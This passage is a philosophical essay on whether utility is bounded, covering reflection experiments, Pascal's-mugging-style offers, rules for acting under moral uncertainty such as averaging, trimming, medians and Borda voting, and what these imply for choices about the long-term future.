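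Of 18 comparisons with a control group, only two showed any sign of a change. Both came from a repeat of the clock experiment and moved people away from the philosophers' answer, but only the effect of the promised money was statistically significant on its own. In the first clock experiment, the same two methods had seemed to move people the other way, so chance may explain both results. Slower participants and those who said they enjoyed analytic thinking gave much the same answers as everyone else. But Byrd explains in *Reflection-Philosophy Order Effects and Correlations Across Samples* that people who do better on tests of reflective thinking tend to agree with philosophers about a similar broken-clock case. This correlation doesn't show whether reflecting produced their answers.

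The experiments that come closest to reflective equilibrium are about population ethics. In *Reflective Equilibrium Behaviour*, Schönegger and Grodeck (2022) let 600 people endorse as many principles as they liked, then asked them to judge cases that might conflict with those principles. Anyone whose verdict contradicted a principle could withdraw the principle, change the verdict or keep both. Judging by the title of the published chapter, *Concrete Over Abstract* (2022), people tended to favour their verdicts on cases. If people treat a ceiling on utility in the same way, they will tend to favour a refusal in a particular case over the principle that twice as many lives are twice as good. But Joan's attitude to small risks also rests on particular cases, such as a single exchange with the devil, so she can't decide which attitude to drop just by favouring cases over principles.

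This reflection is very slight compared with idealisation. Kneer and colleagues distinguish "thin" reflection, which takes only attention and effort, from thicker kinds, such as the philosopher Antti Kauppinen's idea of a conversation in which somebody varies the example, draws out implications and offers other interpretations. The experiments tested only the thin kind. Even after Kauppinen's conversation, people would still have ordinary memories and limited knowledge. None of these studies asked about anything like 10^100 lives, either. If an extra minute of thought doesn't change somebody's mind, that is weak evidence about what years of study would do.

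The results for philosophers are more informative, because many of them had been thinking about the trolley problem for years, though they were still answering a questionnaire. Schwitzgebel and Cushman wouldn't expect the order of the cases to change whether Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote a classic paper on the problem, treats pushing and switching alike. But they haven't found a level of expertise at which the order effect shrinks.

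### Speaking for a future self

Nobody can consult an idealised self, so it is easy to attribute any view to it. A defender of unbounded utility can dismiss every refusal as just how people feel now and say they would accept if they understood the stakes. That may be true, but the love of life without limit is also a present reaction, so if present reactions don't count as evidence, it can't support unbounded utility. Someone who sets aside both reactions is left with whatever confidence they had before considering any intuitions.

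The defender would have a stronger argument by naming a cause that affects only one side. Scope neglect could produce the refusal, but it doesn't easily explain the love of life. This argument is a real one because it can be tested. If people who demonstrably handled the numbers well and believed the odds still refused at every prize, scope neglect would no longer be a good explanation.

Mennen makes the opposite move when he says that agents with unbounded utility are too alien for us to empathise with. This is evidence about people as they are now. An idealised self might be alien too, as Carlsmith's galaxy-sized version of himself is, so finding a preference strange doesn't show that one's idealised self would lack it. Someone who doesn't know where reflection will lead can reasonably expect to keep an attitude she holds firmly, but Joan holds three attitudes firmly and has to lose at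 least one. She keeps refusing in two of the three results in the table, and her utility is bounded in only one of those. So even if we correctly predicted that she would keep refusing, that wouldn't show that her utility would be bounded unless she also stayed consistent.

Further reflection could count against either side. Mennen wants an explicit reason to value lives in proportion to their number at astronomical scales, so he should revise his view if he finds one he can't answer. Kowalczyk's rescue case may be such a reason, at least for people who already exist. Yudkowsky would have to withdraw his claim about every finite lifespan N if he found an exception after thinking about it for longer.

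A longer experiment could test both views. Researchers could randomly assign people to consider Joan's three attitudes in different orders, give them months to study the arguments, and then show each group the other groups' reasons. If nearly everyone ended up consistent and still refused long shots, whatever the order, Mennen's prediction would look much better. If nearly everyone came to accept long shots with large enough prizes, Yudkowsky's would. If the groups still disagreed, Mennen and Yudkowsky would both have to stop speaking as though reflection led to a single answer.

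### Conflicts without a good resolution

Some people's attitudes may never fit together in a way that satisfies them. Christiano gave roughly even odds of this for people who feel that some larger universe always matters far more. He compared them to someone with strong circular preferences, who can come to understand exactly why the preferences clash without finding any of them easier to give up. He saw no reason why a paradox like this must have a satisfying resolution.

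Such a person could still make their values consistent by dropping something. But whatever they dropped, they would go on feeling that they had lost something important. So their idealised self might have no better grounds for choosing what to drop than they have today.

Soares was more hopeful, and listed several ways the puzzle might be resolved. There may be a maximum utility, which would be the value of the best possible arrangement of everything that could exist mathematically. Taking into account that people are part of the universe might make enormous gambles much less probable than their short descriptions suggest. Or utility functions may not extend to whole universes. The first possibility implies a ceiling, but the last implies that it was a mistake to ask about one. He wasn't confident in any of them, and thought that most of the accounts he had heard came from people who had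 "prematurely committed to a resolution".

Christiano's odds limit how sure someone with both attitudes can be that their idealised values are bounded. In the earlier example with invented figures, a person with both the refusal intuition and the love of life without limit ended up 76% confident of a bound. That calculation assumed that something settles which attitude their idealised self would keep. If there is a 50% chance that nothing does, their confidence should be only 38%.

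## Choosing while unsure whether one's utility is bounded

Someone who finds the case for a ceiling much stronger than Christiano's odds suggest might be 99% confident that their idealised utility is bounded. Under the most common rule for acting on this kind of uncertainty, their remaining 1% of doubt still determines whether they should keep the five dollars, even though it would be natural to keep the money and stop worrying.

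The rule treats uncertainty about which utility function is right like uncertainty about the weather. You multiply the utility each function assigns to an option by your credence in that function, add up the results and pick the option with the highest total. Philosophers developed the rule mainly for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend a version called maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness, according to a theory, is the strength of the moral reasons for choosing it. The rule is easy to extend to someone who is unsure which function describes their own idealised values.

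### A small doubt is enough

Let one candidate be the bounded function n/(n + k) with k = 10^100, and let the other be linear. If both give an extra life the same value at today's population, the linear function is n/k. The average is

W(n) = 0.99 × n/(n + k) + 0.01 × n/k.

The first term never exceeds 0.99, but the second grows without limit, so W is unbounded. Any weighted average of a bounded function and an unbounded one is also unbounded, as long as the unbounded one has some weight, because a bounded term can't cancel an unbounded one.

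In the running example, five dollars are worth a thousandth of a life, or about 10^−103 on this scale, and the linear agent pays for a googolplex of lives at any chance above one in a thousand googolplexes. The person who is 99% confident of a ceiling pays when

p × 0.01 × googolplex/10^100 > 10^−103,

which is to say above one in ten googolplexes. Their confidence raises the linear agent's cut-off by a factor of 100, and the stranger can undo that by promising a hundred times as many lives.

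More evidence for a bound doesn't help much. In the earlier Bayesian example, the refusal intuition multiplied the odds of a bound by 4.75. Three independent pieces of evidence that strong would raise the probability of a bound from 50% to 99%. Fifty would leave a probability of roughly one in 10^34 that there is no bound, and the stranger could offset that by adding 34 zeros to his number.

You may be certain that your utility has a ceiling and still act as if it had none, if you don't know how high the ceiling is. Suppose you give a credence of one half to a ceiling worth 10^100 ordinary lives, a quarter to one worth 10^200, an eighth to one worth 10^300, and so on, and that one life has the same value today under every candidate. Each step halves the credence but multiplies the ceiling by 10^100, so your average utility across the candidates, weighted by credence, has no ceiling. To avoid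 this, your credence in very high ceilings would have to fall about as fast as the ceilings rise, and few people have such definite views about how high their ceiling is.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that bounded functions can't rescue the averaging rule if you give any credence to a moral theory without a ceiling, even if most theories have one. An example of a theory without a ceiling is the view that the world gets better in proportion to the total welfare in it. He also thinks it seems rational to value happy days of life in proportion to their number, so we can't be certain that every rational person has bounded utility.

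*Moral Uncertainty* answers that small chances of enormous value cause the same problem under ordinary uncertainty about facts, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it here. But the book notes that the standard solution is to bound the utility function. That doesn't help someone who is unsure whether their utility function is bounded.

### Finding a common scale

The calculation above assumed that one life is worth the same on both functions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities have arbitrary units, so the choices of a bounded agent and a linear agent don't determine how large one agent's unit is relative to the other's. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think there is a scale of choiceworthiness that doesn't depend on any particular theory. On their view, multiplying all of a theory's values by a thousand produces a different theory, on which every option ranks the same but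 more is at stake. For utility functions inferred only from preferences between lotteries, multiplying by a thousand changes nothing, so an idealising subjectivist who wants to average has to find the scale somewhere else.

Giving one ordinary life the same value in both functions is reasonable because they then agree almost exactly about every rescue anyone has ever carried out. You still have to pick the population at which to match them. If you chose 10^105 lives instead of today's population, the linear function would count for ten billion times less, and the stranger would have to promise ten billion times as many lives. Any fixed exchange rate between the functions likewise moves the cut-off but leaves the average unbounded.

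Setting the ranges equal would remove the problem, but only by giving the linear function no weight. The bounded function runs from 0 to 1, and the whole linear function fits into that range only if it is multiplied by zero.

You could instead equalise the ranges over the outcomes at stake in each decision. If the best available outcome is the stranger's N lives, those lives are worth 1 on both functions. Five dollars are worth about 10^−103 on the bounded function and 10^−3/N on the linear one. The person then pays only if the chance is above about 10^−103, just as the bounded agent does. But this happens because the value of the five dollars on the linear function shrinks as the stranger offers more lives.

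*No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill on how hard it would be to reach a nearly ideal future, has a more realistic example. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe people could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone who had been equalising ranges would then have had to cut the weight they gave an unbounded view by a factor of over a billion, in choices whose effects they already knew. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this absurd, because discovering that the universe is bigger is a strange reason to ignore the view on which size matters most.

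They find it more plausible to equalise the functions' variances, meaning how widely each function's values are spread over some fixed probability distribution of outcomes. This can also leave a linear function with no weight. The earlier lottery that gives 2^n lives with probability 3/4^n has a finite expected value, but each of its infinitely many possible results adds 4^n × 3/4^n = 3 to the average of the squares, so the linear function's variance is infinite.

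Baker objects that equalising of any kind ignores how much is at stake according to each view. He imagines someone split evenly between Peter Singer's very demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a self-styled religion that advises people to take it easy. This person should presumably give most of their time and money to the poor, but if the two views have equal influence, there is as much reason to go bowling as to give to charity.

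MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord would choose the scale based on the reasons that made a person take the second view seriously. They describe Sophie, who at first cares more about those close to her and then starts to think that everybody counts equally. If she was moved by the simplicity of that idea, she should probably lower the weight she gives her family to that of strangers. If she was moved by how arbitrary it is who is close to her, she should raise the weight she gives strangers to that of her family. Similarly, people usually take linear utility seriously because they think each further life would matter as much as the lives around them now. That is a reason to keep the value of a life today fixed, and on that scale the stranger wins.

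### Does averaging assume the answer?

In an online discussion of a mugging that uses a St. Petersburg game, one commenter argued that nobody can be sure enough that their utility is bounded to justify refusing the mugger, because any chance that it is unbounded must be multiplied by infinity. Another replied that this argument judges the choice by the unbounded utility function, which is one of the two in dispute. You could just as well start from the bounded function and say that the two do equally well except in muggings, where the bounded one does better.

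The reply's claim that this amounts to being certain of unbounded utility is overstated, since the average gives the linear function only 1% of the weight. But adding up value across the candidates without limit is an attitude to risk, and one that a bounded agent rejects when the uncertainty is about outcomes. The person could cap the total instead.

Baker works through such a proposal. A moderate theory values two options at 10 and 5. A fanatical theory, in which the agent has a credence of 1 in 100,000, values them at 5 and 1,000,000. The credence-weighted averages are about 10 and 15, so the agent chooses the second option, which the fanatical theory favours. If the agent first converts each value x to 100 × tanh(x/100), which levels off at 100, the averages become about 10 and 5, and the agent chooses the first option instead.

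The conversion has a drawback at less extreme odds. Suppose a theory with 49% credence values the first option at 100,000 and the second at nothing, while a theory with 51% credence values the first at nothing and the second at 10,000. After the conversion, both large numbers become 100, and the second option wins even though the first had almost ten times the expected value before the conversion.

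The agent may also be unsure whether to put a ceiling on the total at all. If they average over that question too, the rule without a ceiling again determines the choice because its numbers are larger. Baker suggests that a defender of the ceiling could deny that there are any further rules for this situation. On this view, people who don't know which decision theory is correct should follow the correct one. That stops the regress, but the person with the five dollars still doesn't know what to do.

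### Rules that can ignore a 1% doubt

Acting on whichever function you find most credible is the simplest alternative, and it would let this person refuse whenever the bounded agent does. But the result depends on how you divide up the candidates. Someone with 40% credence in a linear function and 20% in each of three different ceilings would have to follow the linear function, although they think a ceiling is more likely.

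Another option is to ignore possibilities you know to be false, even if your credence in them isn't quite zero. Baker accepts that you may know the stranger is a fraud, but doubts that anyone knows every high-stakes moral theory to be false. Being 99% confident that your utility is bounded hardly seems to count as knowing it either.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) formally compares several decision rules. In one example, a firefighting robot has time to help in only one of two rooms. The first holds a collapsed person, and the second has a 50% chance of holding four people. Under a utilitarian theory, in which the robot has 99% credence, choosing the first room scores −2 and choosing the second scores −1. Under a theory of strict duties, in which it has 1% credence, the scores are −1,000 and −10,000. The averages weighted by credence are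 −11.98 and −100.99, so a robot that follows the higher average chooses the first room, even though it has 99% credence in a theory that favours the second.

The researchers call a rule k-fanatical if, whatever theories and actions you start with, someone could add new theories with a total credence of at most k that would settle the ranking by themselves, against the original theories. They prove the following:

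| Rule | When added theories can always take over |
| --- | --- |
| Highest average | At any credence above zero |
| Best worst-case verdict | At any credence above zero |
| Highest average after trimming up to a share k of credence from each end | Only at a credence above k |
| Highest median | Never at a credence below one half |

If the robot trims 10% from each end, it excludes the theory of strict duties and goes to the room that may hold four people. A person who trims 10% can likewise ignore a 1% credence in linear utility. But if that credence rises from 10% to 11%, the linear function determines the choice again, and the person switches from refusing the stranger to paying him. Someone 76% confident that utility is bounded, as in the earlier example with two conflicting intuitions, would need to trim at least 24% to ignore the linear function.

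The median avoids this sudden change unless the person is close to evenly split. However, once one function has more than half the credence, the others have no effect on the median, no matter what is at stake. In Baker's 49% and 51% case, someone using the median would choose the second option, even if it were worth 1 instead of 10,000. Szabo and colleagues think moderate trimming is probably the best compromise.

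Another approach is a weighted vote among the candidate utility functions. For theories that rank options without saying how much better one is than another, *Moral Uncertainty* recommends the Borda Rule. In its basic form, an option gets one point from each theory for every option that theory ranks lower, and the points are weighted by credence. With only two options, paying and refusing, refusing wins because the bounded function has 99% of the credence. But suppose the stranger says he'll accept any amount from $5.00 to $5.99 for the same promise, which makes 101 options. The bounded function ranks refusing first, then the payments from smallest to largest. The linear function ranks the payments in the same order but puts refusing last. Refusing scores 0.99 × 100 = 99 points, and paying $5.00 scores 0.99 × 99 + 0.01 × 100 = 99.01. Paying $5.00 now wins because the stranger added options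 that both functions rank below it.

An imaginary parliament, in which each utility function gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, takes some account of the stakes because the delegates bargain over what to do. If the person pays, the bounded function's delegates lose only the value of a thousandth of a life, so the linear function's few delegates could probably win their votes with small concessions on other decisions. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a formal bargaining approach and concluded that it isn't completely immune to fanaticism.

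### Using the refusal intuition again

If your intuition that you should refuse to pay the stranger has already helped make you confident that your utility is bounded, you may be counting it twice when you also reject averaging because it would make you pay.

Suppose you start out giving even odds to a ceiling and no ceiling and, independently, to averaging and trimming. Say you would have the refusal intuition with probability 0.95 if there is a ceiling, whichever rule is right. If there is no ceiling, the probability is 0.2 if averaging is right and 0.6 if trimming is right, since a sound habit of disregarding remote possibilities could also produce the intuition. Weighing all four combinations, you should end up 70% confident of a ceiling and 57% confident of trimming. If you had instead used the intuition twice, once to support a ceiling while assuming averaging and once to support trimming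 while assuming no ceiling, you would have reached 83% and 75%. These figures are invented, but they show how the two explanations compete, since the intuition supports trimming less when a ceiling explains it better.

Other cases can count against averaging without this problem. In *Moral Uncertainty*, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% sure that he should lie, but has a 1% credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. The book treats it as obvious that he should lie. The case involves no stranger, no unimaginable population, and no doubt about whether saving ten people is worth much more than saving one. Someone who agrees about Doug therefore has a reason to distrust averaging that they haven't already used to argue for a ceiling.

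A person can also treat the refusal as a fixed point in reflective equilibrium. If they are surer that they should refuse than of any rule, they can reject averaging for that reason. But they shouldn't then treat their refusal under the new rule as further evidence that their utility is bounded.

### Where the shape changes a decision

One commenter in an early discussion of Pascal's mugging wrote that he used to think his utility was unbounded, but the puzzle had convinced him it was probably bounded. This changed the way he lived "not at all", as one would expect if the ceiling were as high as in the running example. He added that someone giving instructions to a generally intelligent AI might have to be less relaxed about the question.

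The shape of a utility function starts to matter when people compare futures of very different sizes. Forethought's essay describes a "common-sense utopia", a happy and free society confined to our solar system. It poses a choice between this utopia for certain and a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal future, with extinction otherwise. People could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so the gamble is vastly better for an agent with linear utility.

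Having a ceiling may not change that verdict, because in decisions about the far future, where the ceiling is can matter more than whether there is one. Suppose the common-sense utopia would contain 10^18 lives in all (an invented number), and there is room for 10^22 such utopias around other stars. That makes 10^40 lives, still almost nothing compared with 10^100, so the bounded agent in the running example takes the gamble too. For the single utopia to be worth 80% of the maximum, k would have to be about 2.5 × 10^17.

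Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a similar conclusion by an argument like the one Mennen considered about a vast multiverse. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, value is nearly linear over the small part humanity can affect. A low ceiling on the difference humanity makes would avoid this near-linearity. But someone who accepts such a ceiling can prefer an option even when an alternative is at least as likely to reach every level of overall goodness, and more likely to reach some.

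Even if value has a low upper limit, a very good future can still be hard to reach. Suppose good and bad things are limited separately, so that x flourishing star systems are worth x/(x + 1) and x miserable ones are worth −x/(x + 1). One flourishing system is then worth 0.5, while a universe with 10^22 flourishing systems and two miserable ones is worth only about 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. If you subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, the large universe is worth almost 1. But then a million galaxies of misery and a million equally weighty galaxies of happiness cancel out, and adding one flourishing system raises the total from 0 to 0.5.

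The choice of scale also affects these decisions. One reader of the essay argued that people should focus on possibilities in which a nearly ideal future is easy to reach, because success there secures all the value, while in other possibilities even a tenfold improvement may leave nearly all of it out of reach. The reply was that this argument fails if the future is easy to get right only because value has a low ceiling. The argument treats 100% of a bounded maximum as worth the same as 100% of a linear one, but that equality comes only from how people write the numbers down.

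The essay compares a safe plan with an ambitious one. The safe plan has a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. In the essay's illustrative figures, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 of the best future under the bounded function and 0.0001 under the linear one. Under both functions, the worst future is as bad as the best one is good.

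| | Safe plan | Ambitious plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded function | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Linear function, best future worth 1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Linear function, one life worth the same as on the bounded function | about 2,000 | 24,000 |
| 99% bounded, 1% linear, best future worth 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 99% bounded, 1% linear, one life worth the same | about 21 | about 241 |

In the rows that give one life the same value under both functions, the bounded function is n/(n + k), where k is a quarter of the utopia's population. The ambitious plan then wins once the person's credence in the linear function exceeds about 1 in 130,000. No possibility in this choice is as improbable as the stranger's story.

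The remaining doubt could also be about whether utility has a floor. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a third function, with a ceiling but no floor, on which the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. If the person gives their 1% credence to that function instead of the linear one, the ambitious plan scores about −9.4, far worse than extinction.
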